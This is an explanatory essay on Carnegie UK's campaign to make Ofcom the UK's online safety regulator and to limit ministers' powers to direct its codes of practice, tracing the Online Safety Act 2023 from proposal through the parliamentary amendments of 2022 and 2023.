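# Carnegie UK on Ofcom as online safety regulator and ministers' powers over it

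## The 2019 proposal to make Ofcom the regulator

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies and many other online services to protect people in the UK from certain kinds of harm. Ofcom (the Office of Communications), which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms, enforces it. The Act also gives the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for online safety, powers over Ofcom, including a power to order changes to the codes of practice that Ofcom writes for companies. Carnegie UK, a charity that had proposed a similar law in April 2019, wanted Ofcom to be the regulator and wanted to limit ministers' influence over it. The dispute is about how far an elected government should be able to steer a regulator whose decisions affect what people can say and see online.

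The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded Carnegie UK in 1913 to improve the well-being of people in Great Britain and Ireland. Its earlier papers carry the name Carnegie UK Trust. Lorna Woods, Professor of Internet Law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant and a trustee of the charity, developed the proposal. They started with unpaid blog posts in early 2018. *Online harm reduction* (2019) brought their work together and came out just before the government published its own plans.

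The proposal centres on a statutory duty of care. Parliament would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm from their services. British law has long put duties of this kind on employers towards their staff and on occupiers of buildings towards visitors. Woods and Perrin saw a social media service as a similar sort of place. The company chooses the software, the terms of service and the resources it spends on enforcing them, so it should answer for the risks those choices create. The duty would apply to the design of the service, not to each post. A company running a video service for teenagers, for example, would have to think about age checks and parental controls before anyone came to harm.

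Codes of practice give companies something more concrete to work from. In a code, the regulator lists measures, and a company that takes them counts as complying with its duty. The UK government's full response to the *Online Harms White Paper* consultation (2020) gave the example of limiting the ability of anonymous adults to contact children. Ministers also planned to let companies use other methods if they could show Ofcom that these worked equally well. Whoever controls the text of the codes therefore has a large say in what companies do.

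### Why a duty of care needs a regulator

In chapter 10 of the April 2019 paper, Woods and Perrin first considered whether a regulator was necessary. Two important duties of care, under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 and the Defective Premises Act 1972, have no regulator, so the injured person goes to court. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has a regulator, now the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). They attributed the difference to the balance of power between the two sides. A homeowner can realistically sue a builder, but an employee is in a far weaker position against an employer, as is a trade union against a multinational. They saw social media users, even businesses, as being in a similar position to the employee, because litigation is costly and the platform holds most of the knowledge about how its systems work.

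They wanted the regulator to do more than supplement the courts. Individuals could not sue for breach of the new duty or take their own complaints to the regulator, although designated bodies could bring a "super-complaint". Woods and Perrin (2019) had explained in *Internet Harm Reduction*, an earlier version of the proposal, that very few people could have used a right to sue without legal aid. The regulator would instead run a repeating cycle. It would draw up a template for measuring harm, and each company would take the measurements, publish them, act on a plan to reduce the harm, and measure again. If the harm did not fall, the regulator could impose sanctions. This design makes enforcement depend almost entirely on a single body, so anyone able to put pressure on that body can influence the whole regime.

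Woods and Perrin insisted that the regulator be independent of both government and industry. A regulator under pressure from either could not decide on the evidence, and the public would not find it credible. They thought independence mattered more than usual here because regulating speech affects fundamental rights. They considered adequate money and expertise part of independence. They quickly dismissed self-regulation because it works best where the industry's interests match the public's, and in this case the two differed.

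### Why Ofcom

Woods and Perrin rejected a new regulator because it would take too long and cost too much. They used Ofcom itself as an example. Ministers first proposed it in December 2000 and Parliament passed a short Act to create it in 2002, but it did not open until 29 December 2003, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices. They argued that an existing body could start faster, spread its overheads and draw on staff who already knew the work. Carnegie UK had made the same argument to a House of Commons committee five months earlier, in its *Response to the DCMS Select Committee Interim Report* (2018), and named Ofcom as its choice.

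The April paper compared five existing bodies.

| Body | Its work at the time | Woods and Perrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) | Advertising, including sponsored posts | Too tightly focused on advertising; a broad new task could damage its core work |
| British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) | Film ratings; age checks for online pornography | Hands full with age checks; its independence was an open question |
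| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection | Taking on new powers and more than doubling in size; could not absorb another set of duties |
| HSE | Safety at work | Strong record on managing risk and over 800 scientists and analysts, but no specialism in online industries |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting and telecoms | Over 15 years' experience of digital issues, strong research, proven independence, used to dealing with multinationals |

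They also thought Ofcom was large enough to add a unit for online harm "without unbalancing the organisation". It had 790 staff and an annual income of £110 million to £120 million.

The comparison is about a page long and is more a set of judgements than a study. Woods and Perrin acknowledged that they had not investigated how independent the BBFC was. Their objection to the ICO concerned its workload in 2018–19 and would have weakened with time. Perrin had also been "a driving force" behind the creation of Ofcom, their preferred regulator, as disclosed on the paper's first page. But the Commons Science and Technology Committee had already chosen Ofcom too, and wanted it in the role by October 2019. Ofcom was also the only one of the five bodies with long experience of both judging media content and regulating large communications companies.

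### Who would write the codes

The government's *Online Harms White Paper*, which opened for consultation on 8 April 2019, proposed a statutory duty of care and an independent regulator. Carnegie UK later described this proposal, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, as "a variant of the Carnegie model". But ministers had not chosen a regulator, and they wanted the Home Secretary to control the codes on terrorism and on child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA).

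Carnegie UK disagreed on both points in its *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019). It wanted ministers to name Ofcom immediately, because a new body would need years to earn a reputation that companies took seriously. It could not support a Home Secretary drafting codes about speech, "even the most extreme and harmful speech". It also suggested a shadow regulator, which could start work with companies and users before Parliament had legislated. Fertility treatment provided a precedent, as a voluntary licensing authority operated from 1985 until the statutory one took over in 1991.

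In December 2019 Carnegie UK published its *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, by Woods, Perrin and their colleague Maeve Walsh. Section 5 would have required Ofcom to approve codes on six general subjects, such as risk assessment and service design, and on two specific ones, national security and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom would have had to consult companies, users and others affected, normally for at least a month. It could write a code itself or adopt one from an industry body, a children's group or the Secretary of State, but nobody could make it adopt one it did not want.

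The Secretary of State would have a small role in making the codes. The minister would receive a copy of each draft, and Ofcom would have to hear the minister's views. If Ofcom wanted to make a code binding, it could send the final version to the Secretary of State, who would have to lay it before Parliament. Either House could block it within 40 days. Section 5 gave ministers no power to alter the wording. Woods, Perrin and Walsh called this an "air gap" between the executive and the regulator, and said it followed the norms Parliament had established over decades for broadcasting.

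They also wanted Ofcom to start before the main law was ready. One way to do this was a paving bill, a short measure that lets a body prepare for duties a later Act will give it. Ofcom was itself created under one in 2002. Carnegie UK worked on the new bill with Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer. The charity explained in *Lord McNally Statement on Private Members Bill* (2019) that the bill would have required the Secretary of State to instruct Ofcom to act as interim regulator. Parliament could then have debated the full regime with draft codes in front of it. McNally introduced the bill on 14 January 2020. A month later, in a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms Legislation* (2020), he warned the minister that she would soon be back to explain that Ofcom had not prepared because it had "neither the funds nor the mandate". The bill never became law, and the UK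 Parliament's page for the *Online Harms Reduction Regulator (Report) Bill* (2020) lists no version later than the first.

### How the government came to choose Ofcom

By the time McNally spoke, ministers had nearly decided on a regulator. On 12 February 2020 they announced, in the UK government's *Government minded to appoint Ofcom as online harms regulator*, that Ofcom was their preferred choice. The consultation had not led them to that choice. It drew over 2,400 responses, but only 38% of people using the online portal answered the question about who should regulate, and 62% of those wanted a new public body. Among those who preferred an existing body, Ofcom was the most popular suggestion.

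The UK government gave its reasons in its initial response to the *Online Harms White Paper* consultation, published the same day. Ofcom had recently taken on regulation of the BBC. It already had relationships with many of the large online companies, and had experience of dealing with large numbers of small businesses through licensing radio spectrum. Its investigations already followed the risk-based approach that ministers had in mind. These reasons overlap with Woods and Perrin's, but the government barely mentioned the delay and expense of building a new body, which had been central to their case.

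It is hard to say how much credit Carnegie UK deserves for the choice of regulator. In its *Letter to DCMS Secretary of State Introducing a Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, the charity told Nicky Morgan, then the minister in charge, that its work with her officials and her predecessor had led to the adoption of the duty of care model. Its influence on the choice of Ofcom is less direct. Ofcom was the only candidate mentioned in the White Paper, and the Commons committee had also recommended it (though Carnegie UK counts that committee among the bodies its work influenced).

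On 15 December 2020 ministers confirmed that the legislation would name Ofcom as the regulator. They would set the codes' objectives in the Act, and Ofcom would issue the codes after consultation. This was close to the division of labour Carnegie UK had asked for. Carnegie UK objected to ministerial control again in 2021, when the government's draft Bill gave the Secretary of State a power to direct Ofcom.

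### Speed and cost since 2019

Woods and Perrin had argued for Ofcom largely on grounds of urgency, warning that harms might be out of control if the country waited three or four years. The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent in October 2023, four and a half years after the White Paper, and the first codes came into force in 2025. Most of that time went on policy and legislation, so the choice of regulator evidently did not cause the delay. Ofcom itself had taken three years to set up, and a new body begun in 2019 might well have been ready before there was a law for it to enforce.

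The choice did allow some early preparation. On the day of the February announcement, Ofcom (2020) said that, if appointed, it would consider what voluntary steps it could take before legislation. Its spending on online safety goes back to that year. In 2023/24, the year the Act passed, its Online Safety Group had 189 full-time equivalent posts, excluding staff in legal, enforcement and research teams, according to the minister Feryal Clark's written answer, *Ofcom: Staff* (2025). So McNally's fear of a regulator left without funds was too gloomy, even though his bill failed.

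The estimate of the law's length was even less accurate. In April 2019 Woods and Perrin guessed six sections and thirty clauses. Their own draft, eight months later, had 20 sections and about 60 clauses, and it was that short only because it amended the Communications Act 2003 and reused powers Ofcom already had. The Act that Parliament passed has 241 sections and 17 schedules. Their timetable relied on a short bill, and so on ministers wanting one, but the government chose a more elaborate scheme, with different duties for different categories of content and of company. The comparison of lengths is therefore partly between two different laws.

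Woods and Perrin expected the work to need resources in the "low tens of millions of pounds", apparently per year. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, later told Parliament that the total since 2020 is about £281.3 million, including £92 million of projected spending for 2025/26 (Narayan (2026), *Internet: Safety*). That leaves roughly £190 million for the preceding years, an average of about £40 million a year, which is moderately above the estimate. The 2025/26 figure is three or four times the estimate, and inflation explains only a little of the gap.

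The prediction that Ofcom could take on the work without unbalancing itself also looks doubtful. An earlier answer, Narayan (2025), *Internet: Safety*, put the online safety directorate at about 550 full-time staff in 2025/26. The figure for October 2026 is about 450, though that may be a narrower count. Either number is more than half of Ofcom's total workforce in 2019, and the £92 million is around four-fifths of its total income then. The job is still expanding. In June 2026 Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, wrote to the department to say that Ofcom was ready to implement a social media ban for children.

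## Carnegie UK's case against ministers directing Ofcom

The draft Online Safety Bill, published on 12 May 2021, let the Secretary of State intervene in Ofcom's work at several points, including the writing of codes. Carnegie UK objected in its first analysis, *The Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), and was still objecting in July 2023, when the Bill was close to passing. In *Secretary of State's powers and the draft Online Safety Bill*, Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) described opposition to these powers as a rare point of unity between safety campaigners who wanted a tough law and free speech campaigners who opposed much of it.

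A September 2021 post by Carnegie UK identified four powers. Carnegie UK later added a fifth, covering directions in "special circumstances". The clause numbers changed as the Online Safety Bill went through Parliament.

| Power | Clauses in the 2021 draft | Clauses by mid-2023 | What the Secretary of State could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic priorities | 57 and 109 | 155 | Set priorities that Ofcom must take into account |
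| Priority content | 41 and 47 | 54 and 198 | Choose the kinds of content that the safety duties treat as priorities |
| Direction on codes | 33 | 39 | Order Ofcom to change a draft code to reflect government policy (later, "for reasons of public policy") |
| Guidance to Ofcom | 113 | 159 | Tell Ofcom how ministers expect it to use its powers |
| Special circumstances | 112 | 158 | Direct Ofcom to respond to a threat to public health, public safety or national security |

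Carnegie UK objected most strongly to ministers' powers over Ofcom's codes and guidance. Perrin and colleagues called these powers "simply egregious" and wanted Parliament to delete them, but they only wanted to narrow the powers over strategic priorities and priority content. They thought Parliament and ministers could decide what Ofcom should achieve, and Ofcom should decide how to achieve it. When ministers order Ofcom to rewrite a code, they interfere with that second decision, because the codes set out what companies should do in practice.

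The charity also compiled a table of every role the Bill gave the Secretary of State. The June 2023 version, *OSB HL Bill 151 (amended in Committee)*, described many of the powers as minor or necessary. It marked only two clauses for deletion, 158 and 159, and noted that the government had by then tabled amendments to clause 39.

### The broadcasting comparison

Carnegie UK's main argument was that ministers had no such powers over television and radio. Under the Communications Act 2003, as Perrin and colleagues described it, Parliament gave Ofcom a list of objectives for its broadcasting codes and left it to write them, without requiring it to report back. Later laws let ministers direct Ofcom on some matters, but the powers in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 did not cover content, and the power in the Digital Economy Act 2017 excluded Ofcom's content rules. On this reading, Parliament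 had considered powers of direction more than once and had kept them away from content each time.

Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*, described ministers' powers over broadcast content under the 2003 Act as "None." They complained that ministers who spoke of aligning the Bill with that Act did not mention that its powers of direction covered radio spectrum and wires. "None" is slightly too strong, because section 336 lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom to direct licensed broadcasters to carry an announcement or leave out specified material. But it gives ministers no say over the text of Ofcom's codes, so the comparison holds on the point in dispute.

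In June 2022, Perrin and Edina Harbinja, a senior lecturer at Aston Law School, gave evidence to a sub-committee of MPs. Perrin cited film, advertising and broadcasting as precedents for regulating content that is legal but harmful. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Harbinja replied that those rules apply to powerful industries, whereas online rules affect what users say to each other. She still agreed with Perrin that the Secretary of State's powers could compromise Ofcom's independence. Her distinction arguably helps his case against those powers, since ministers have more opportunity to do damage when the rules reach ordinary people's speech.

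Carnegie UK also appealed to politicians' self-interest, arguing in its first analysis that a governing party that does not interfere with the regulator gains the same protection once it loses office. Any power over speech codes that a minister takes also passes to every successor, including those from other parties.

### International standards

Carnegie UK argued that ministers' powers to direct Ofcom went against the UK's international commitments. It relied on three texts, which support the argument to different degrees.

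The oldest is a Council of Europe recommendation from 2000 on broadcasting regulators. Carnegie UK quoted it at length in September 2021, in evidence to the Joint Committee on the draft Bill, a committee of MPs and peers. Under the quoted passage, a regulator's members should not "take any instructions from any person or body", and the rules should protect them from political forces and economic interests. The passage does not deal directly with a minister's legal power over a code, but if Ofcom's board has to rewrite a code on a minister's orders, its members are taking instructions in any ordinary sense. Carnegie UK claimed only that the draft Bill contravened the recommendation's "general principle", which seems fair.

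In the same evidence, Carnegie UK applied the recommendation to appointments. The government was re-running the competition to chair Ofcom, even though some candidates had qualified under the original rules. Carnegie UK accepted that the re-run followed due process but thought it was hard to reconcile with the UK's commitments.

The second text, a joint statement from 2013, fits the argument more closely. It accepts that governments need to take key policy decisions but leaves implementation to a body protected from political interference, which is almost exactly the division of roles Carnegie UK wanted. But the statement concerned the switch to digital terrestrial television. Perrin and colleagues also overstated its status by writing that the UK had "agreed" to it. Free-expression specialists at four international organisations issued the statement, and the UK belongs to two of those organisations,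 the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

The third text is the most useful to Carnegie UK. In April 2022, a month after the government introduced the Bill, the Council of Europe adopted a statement that "media and communication governance should be independent and impartial". The statement covers communications generally, and the government had supported it. None of the three texts could stop Parliament from granting the powers, but ministers had to explain why a principle they had just endorsed did not apply to their own Bill.

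Julian Knight, the Conservative MP chairing the June 2022 hearing, made a democratic case for the powers, saying that the Secretary of State is an elected politician and Ofcom's staff are not. He added that Ofcom already oversaw the BBC and would now regulate some of the largest companies on earth, which would make its chair and chief executive almost the most powerful unelected people in the country. Perrin answered that police chiefs, who can arrest people, were far more powerful, and that the government had produced no evidence that Ofcom would be too strong. He also asked why ministers had signed the April statement if they believed in clause 40, which then contained the power of direction.

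That shows an inconsistency, but it does not really answer Knight's question about who should be accountable for the codes. Carnegie UK gave a better answer in its evidence to the Joint Committee. It said that Parliament, which is also elected, would set the framework and scrutinise the priorities. It added that Parliament had trusted media regulators with difficult content decisions for decades, and that an independent regulator could adapt much faster than Parliament could legislate.

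### How a direction could damage a code

Under the Bill, Ofcom would send each draft code to the Secretary of State, who could either put it before Parliament or direct Ofcom to change it. Ofcom would then revise the draft and send it back, and the minister could issue another direction. Perrin told the MPs that clause 40 allowed "infinite ping-pong". The minister could keep rejecting drafts until satisfied, and Parliament would see only the final one.

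In its March 2023 briefing for peers, *Online Safety Bill*, Carnegie UK took the provision for repeated directions as a sign that ministers were willing to "wear OFCOM down" and were preparing for "an irrational or highly disputed request". This is speculation about motive, and no minister had yet had the chance to use the power. But the clause is a concern whatever the motive, because if Ofcom knows that a minister can return a draft any number of times, it has a reason to write something the minister will accept in the first place. The power could then affect a code without a minister issuing any direction for Parliament or the public to see.

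Carnegie UK also objected on legal grounds. Courts can overturn a public body's decision on judicial review if it is irrational, so Ofcom has to show how its evidence led to its code. Carnegie UK argued that if Ofcom had followed a logical process to reach a draft, an order to change it "for reasons of public policy" would be hard to defend as rational. A company unhappy with the code would then have grounds to challenge it. Perrin had worked in the department responsible and could not see how it could repeatedly improve on the work of a regulator with Ofcom's research capacity. Carnegie UK said Ofcom itself had noted that the public policy ground might weaken the regime.

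This argument works best where a direction contradicts Ofcom's findings. It is weaker where a code involves matters of judgement, such as how much cost to impose on small companies for a modest gain in safety, because a minister could look at the same evidence and rationally choose differently. Carnegie UK's criticism of the broad wording was stronger. Under the draft Bill, ministers could direct Ofcom to make a code reflect "government policy", which the 2022 Bill changed to "public policy". In *The Online Safety Bill* (March 2022), the charity called the new phrase more normal language but could not tell what difference it would make in practice.

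### Guidance and special circumstances

The power to give guidance looks milder, because Ofcom would only have to "have regard" to the guidance. Carnegie UK called it tactical guidance, to distinguish it from the statement of strategic priorities. That statement sets broad aims, and the minister has to consult on it and put a draft before Parliament. The guidance could cover almost anything Ofcom did under the Bill. The minister would have to consult Ofcom, but not Parliament or the public, and Parliament would receive the guidance only once it was final. The main restriction was that ministers could normally revise it only every three years.

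Woods and colleagues argued that Ofcom could not ignore such guidance and would have to consider whether to apply it each time it made a relevant decision. That would add work, slow Ofcom down, leave companies less certain about the rules and possibly change the decisions. They thought ministers would have enough influence without the guidance, through the strategic priorities and two years of intense discussion with Ofcom while the regime was being set up. They wrote that Parliament could add the power after a five-year review if guidance still proved necessary, and that anything more "smacks of insecurity".

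Carnegie UK's evidence to the Joint Committee cited the first ten years of Oftel, the telecoms regulator that Ofcom replaced, as an example of what happens when a regulator has too little freedom. It argued that where a regulator has too few resources or too rigid a set of rules, dominant companies can frustrate the regime and Parliament has to keep legislating to catch up. However, the example is about rigid rules, and ministerial guidance could in principle make a regime more flexible.

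Carnegie UK's objection to the special circumstances power developed later. In 2021 it said only that it did not understand what the clause would achieve in a crisis, but by 2023 it wanted the clause removed. Under the clause, if the Secretary of State had "reasonable grounds" to believe there was a threat to the public's health or safety, or to national security, they could direct Ofcom to give priority to that threat in its media literacy work, which helps people understand and judge what they find online. They could also direct Ofcom to issue a public statement notice, which requires companies to say publicly what they are doing about the threat.

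Woods and colleagues found the threshold far too low. The threat did not have to be serious or significant, and although the clause's title referred to special circumstances, its text referred only to "circumstances". They said there was no time limit and no review, though the March 2023 briefing specified that each direction had to state a period, which could be of any length. A minister could also aim a notice at a single company, which Woods and colleagues called "invidious". A government in a dispute with one platform could thus make that platform explain itself publicly on a topic the government chose.

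This power was probably the least dangerous to free speech of those Carnegie UK wanted to delete. Ministers could not use it to rewrite a code or have a post taken down, and they had to publish their reasons in most cases. In its March 2023 briefing, Carnegie UK wanted to remove the ability to direct, but said that if ministers meant these as emergency powers, Parliament should at least limit them to emergencies.

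### What ministers could still do

Carnegie UK wanted ministers to have a say in the regime, but its redraft of the Bill limited their powers. It gave the redraft to the Joint Committee in November 2021, with notes titled *Simplifying and strengthening the draft Online Safety Bill*. The redraft deleted clause 33, the power of direction. It kept the statement of strategic priorities but said the statement could not require companies to take particular steps or act on particular items of content.

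Priority harms would go into a schedule to the Bill, so that Parliament could debate the first list before the regime began. Ofcom would then research how common and severe each kind of harm was and recommend changes to the list, and the Secretary of State would put them to Parliament under the affirmative procedure. The drafters were unsure whether the law could force a minister to act on a recommendation, so the minister might still have been able to block a change by doing nothing.

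The redraft removed the guidance power and instead gave Ofcom "complete discretion in the carrying out of its functions", including enforcement. It also required ministers to publish Ofcom's budget for several years at a time, and to get the consent of the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee before appointing or dismissing members of Ofcom's board. The consent requirement would have given MPs a veto over who runs Ofcom, which goes well beyond removing the new powers in the Bill.

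Carnegie UK's position on national security directions changed over time. Its first analysis of the draft Bill asked only to remove the "government policy" ground for directions, but the November redraft removed the security ground too. The March 2022 analysis, as amended that April, proposed a compromise in which ministers could alert Ofcom to a security problem and give it high-level guidance, but Ofcom would decide what to do about it. A public safety crisis as serious as Covid would count as a matter of national security. To make this workable, Carnegie UK's *Submission to Online Safety Bill Committee* (2022) asked for Ofcom's board to include people with suitable expertise and security vetting.

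By March 2023 the charity was backing a simpler replacement from the Labour peer Lord Stevenson. His amendment would have removed clause 39 and allowed the Secretary of State to write to Ofcom with observations on any code it was preparing. The minister would have to publish each letter within a week. Ofcom would have to give the letter "due regard", but the letter would not be a direction. When Ofcom submitted the code, it would have to publish how it had considered the minister's views. Carnegie UK called this the conventional way for a UK government to deal with a regulator. It also wanted both Houses to approve any code that followed such a letter.

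Letters would have answered the objection to private pressure, since everyone could read what the minister had asked for and how Ofcom had responded. But Ofcom would still have had to weigh the minister's views, the burden that Carnegie UK complained of in the guidance power. The amendment also set no limit on the number of letters, although Carnegie UK said the number "should not be infinite". The letters would have dealt only with codes in preparation, while guidance could cover nearly all of Ofcom's online safety work.

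Carnegie UK's example of the method was Russia Today, the Russian state-funded television channel, which lost its UK licence in March 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Carnegie UK pointed out that broadcasting law has no equivalent of the clause 39 powers, and said the Secretary of State had still resolved the case, on national security grounds, through public correspondence with Ofcom. The case shows that Ofcom can act quickly on a security concern without an order. But Ofcom had its own reasons to act against the channel, so it doesn't show what would happen if a minister saw a serious threat and Ofcom disagreed.

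## The government's case and the amendments of 2022 and 2023

The government's case was strongest on national security, because a minister can hardly put secret intelligence in a public letter to the regulator. In January 2023 Paul Scully, the minister then handling the Bill, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government sometimes knows things Ofcom does not, for example during a security incident. The committee asked whether he had considered a more conventional approach, such as an open exchange with the regulator. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords question ‘extensive’ government online safety powers*, Scully replied that this might not suit matters like national security.

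Secrecy alone does not justify an order, since officials could brief Ofcom privately and leave the decision to its board. Ministers also needed to show that the government should have the final say if Ofcom heard the intelligence and still disagreed. That is reasonable for national security, because Parliament and voters hold the government responsible for it. It is much harder to defend for "public policy", the ground in the Bill at the time, because that term could cover almost anything.

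Ministers also argued that a new and very broad regime needed oversight by elected politicians. Lord Parkinson, who took the Bill through the Lords, said in a speech quoted by Carnegie UK that the aim was to balance Ofcom's independence with oversight by Parliament and the elected government. Orla McRae, an official in the department, told the Lords committee that technology moves too fast for anyone to predict every harm. She described the powers as "checks and balances" to keep the regime as Parliament intended.

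Lord Moylan, a Conservative backbencher, made the democratic argument more forcefully than any minister. In July 2023, according to Hansard, he asked whom the public could complain to if Ofcom's decisions forced Wikipedia to close its minority-language sites. Ministers would have had no say, and an MP could only press the Secretary of State. He therefore opposed the government's own amendments, which reduced the powers of the only elected party in the relationship. Parkinson answered that Ofcom was accountable to Parliament, and that its chair and chief executive had appeared before a Lords committee the day before. Moylan's example also shows that the power of direction could do little for accountability in general, because it would have helped Wikipedia only if the problem lay in a draft code.

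Ministers presented the power's narrow scope as a safeguard. Damian Collins, the Bill's minister in July 2022, told MPs that the power applied only while a code was in draft, and that the Secretary of State could not phone Ofcom at any time to have a code changed. His example was a minister who read a draft and decided that Ofcom had given technology companies "too easy a ride". Such a minister would want to protect users more than Ofcom did, whereas Carnegie UK had worried mainly about political interference with speech.

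Collins's account did not quite match the clause. A Carnegie UK briefing quotes him as saying that the minister would "not dictate to Ofcom but ask it to come back with amendments". But Ofcom had to comply with a direction, so he was describing something closer to the published letters that Carnegie UK preferred. He also said that codes were fixed once Parliament had approved them. Under the Bill at the time, however, the Secretary of State could make Ofcom review a terrorism or CSEA code already in force, and could order changes even if Ofcom saw no need for any.

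McRae added that a direction would follow a long public consultation, so everyone would already know what Ofcom had proposed. Lord Lipsey, a Labour member of the committee, still feared that business contacts could privately lobby a minister to change a code in their favour. He also objected that the minister would decide what counted as exceptional, and that by the time Parliament considered the matter, it would be "water under the bridge".

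### How the wording changed

| Stage | Grounds for a direction | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Bill, May 2021 | To ensure the code "reflects government policy"; also national security or public safety for terrorism and CSEA codes | No order to include a particular step; either House could block the code |
| Bill, March 2022 | "Reasons of public policy"; the same extra grounds for terrorism and CSEA codes | Both Houses had to approve changes made on public policy grounds |
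| Ministers' promise, 7 July 2022 | National security, public safety, public health, international relations and obligations, economic policy, burden to business | Only "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Government amendments, 12 July 2023 | The July 2022 list without economic policy and burden to business | Exceptional reasons for most directions; details published when the minister gives a direction |
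| Section 44 of the Act, October 2023 | The same shorter list | Ministers must also tell Parliament about any direction they do not publish |

The Joint Committee on the draft Bill had asked the government to remove ministers' powers to direct Ofcom on government policy and to give it guidance. It also wanted both Houses to approve every code. Ministers kept both powers in the UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report on the draft Online Safety Bill* (2022). They said they might need to direct Ofcom if a code could have "an adverse economic or public policy impact", but would do so only in exceptional circumstances.

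The word "exceptional" did not appear in the clause. When a committee of MPs examined the Bill in mid-2022, the minister Chris Philp resisted amendments to remove the public policy ground and repeated the assurance. Carnegie UK's *What's next?* pointed out that the Bill did not restrict ministers in this way. Philp suggested that future regulators could consult Hansard to see what the government had meant. Labour also tried and failed to delete the guidance power at this stage.

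Nadine Dorries, then the Secretary of State, made some concessions in a written statement on 7 July 2022, promising to put the "exceptional" test into the Bill and to replace "public policy" with a list of reasons. Five days later, MPs debated further amendments from the Conservative Sir Jeremy Wright, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, and Labour's Alex Davies-Jones. Labour wanted to replace the powers of direction with a power to write letters that Ofcom would have to consider. The government rejected all of these amendments and left its own until the Bill reached the Lords.

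Dorries's list would have changed less than it seemed to. "Economic policy" and "burden to business" covered the example ministers had given in March, and most codes impose some cost on business. In a briefing in early 2023, Carnegie UK advised peers to resist the concession because the grounds were still very wide.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a similar view after hearing from Scully. Its chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, called the proposed change "cosmetic and inadequate" in a letter to Michelle Donelan, by then Secretary of State. The committee found the evidence for the economic grounds particularly poor. It wanted to delete the public policy ground and let ministers write to Ofcom about national security, terrorism, public safety or child sexual exploitation. Ofcom would have to consider the letters but would not be bound by them, though the committee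 expected it to follow the minister's course in an emergency. Stowell told the Lords at Second Reading, the first full debate on the Bill there, that clause 39 was "direct and unnecessary interference".

In March 2023, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, also called for clause 39 to be removed or amended, according to Carnegie UK. Carnegie UK said the Lords Constitution Committee had noted concerns as well.

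### The July 2023 amendments

Parkinson dropped both economic grounds in the amendments he brought to the Lords on 12 July 2023, telling peers he had heard the strength of feeling at the previous stage. He said the remaining grounds closely matched section 5 of the Communications Act 2003 and were limited to matters "genuinely beyond Ofcom's remit as a regulator". This was a much better argument than the one ministers had made in 2022. Ofcom can judge for itself whether a safety measure costs companies too much, but it has no special knowledge of foreign policy or military threats. However, the comparison with the 2003 Act covered only the grounds. The section 5 power does not extend to broadcast content, a difference Carnegie UK had long complained about.

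Woods and colleagues had responded two days earlier, once the amendments were available. They welcomed the "general thrust" of the amendments but still wanted to remove the power. They also worried that a minister could use a direction to get around safeguards elsewhere in the Bill, such as those on encryption. The ban on ordering a particular measure gives some protection, because a minister could not tell Ofcom to add a named scanning tool to a code. But a direction could still demand a result that companies would struggle to achieve without such a tool.

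Stowell had four amendments of her own, which her committee supported. Amendments 139 and 140 dealt with secrecy. The government's text let ministers withhold a direction if publishing it would threaten national security, public safety or international relations, and those were also among the main grounds for giving one. Stowell feared that Parliament might never hear about some directions, so she wanted ministers to disclose at least that they had given one and its broad subject. Parkinson accepted the idea and promised to return with tidier wording.

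Amendments 144 and 145, which Carnegie UK supported, would have limited ministers to the number of directions needed to achieve the first one's objective. Parkinson refused them. He argued that the Bill did not require a direction to have a particular objective, so there would be nothing to measure later directions against. He also said the amendments were unnecessary because a minister would need exceptional reasons each time. Stowell called this "an odd defence". In her view, the exceptional test mattered when the minister first intervened but did little to limit the exchanges that followed.

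Parkinson's drafting point has some force, but Parliament could have required each direction to state an objective. His second point does not cover every case, because the final Act requires no exceptional reason for a direction to comply with an international obligation, or for one on a terrorism or CSEA code for national security or public safety. A minister could therefore send those drafts back repeatedly without meeting the high bar Parkinson described.

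The government brought its own version of amendments 139 and 140 to the Lords on 6 September 2023, at the Bill's last stage there. Hansard (2023) records Stowell saying that the changes together met her committee's concerns. She would have liked a limit on the number of exchanges, but thought the new transparency made endless exchanges much less likely.

### How sections 43 to 45 work

The final procedure is in sections 43 to 45 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*.

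1. Ofcom consults the Secretary of State and many others while it prepares a code, then sends the minister a draft. It had 18 months from the passing of the Act to submit the first codes on illegal content and children's safety, with the option of extending the deadline by up to a year.
2. The minister must put the draft before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they intend to give a direction. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later.
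3. A minister who wants changes must have one of the permitted grounds. The direction must normally include reasons, and it cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure.
4. The minister must publish the direction and put it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If publication would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations, the minister must instead publish a notice giving the kind of code involved and the reason for withholding the direction.
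5. Ofcom must comply. It sends back a revised draft and publishes a document explaining how it has changed the code.
6. The minister can give further directions on the permitted grounds, with no limit on their number. Once satisfied, the minister puts the revised draft before Parliament.

To direct changes to most codes, the minister must believe that the changes are necessary for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. For terrorism and CSEA codes, the reasons must be exceptional only if they relate to public health or foreign relations. The minister can also direct changes to any new code to comply with an international obligation.

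For reasons of national security or public safety, ministers can also require Ofcom to review a terrorism or CSEA code that is already in force. If Ofcom concludes that no change is necessary, the minister has 45 days to order one.

Both Houses must approve a code changed for an exceptional reason or an international obligation. Parliament's check is lighter where ministers need the least justification, because a terrorism or CSEA code changed for ordinary national security or public safety reasons passes unless either House objects.

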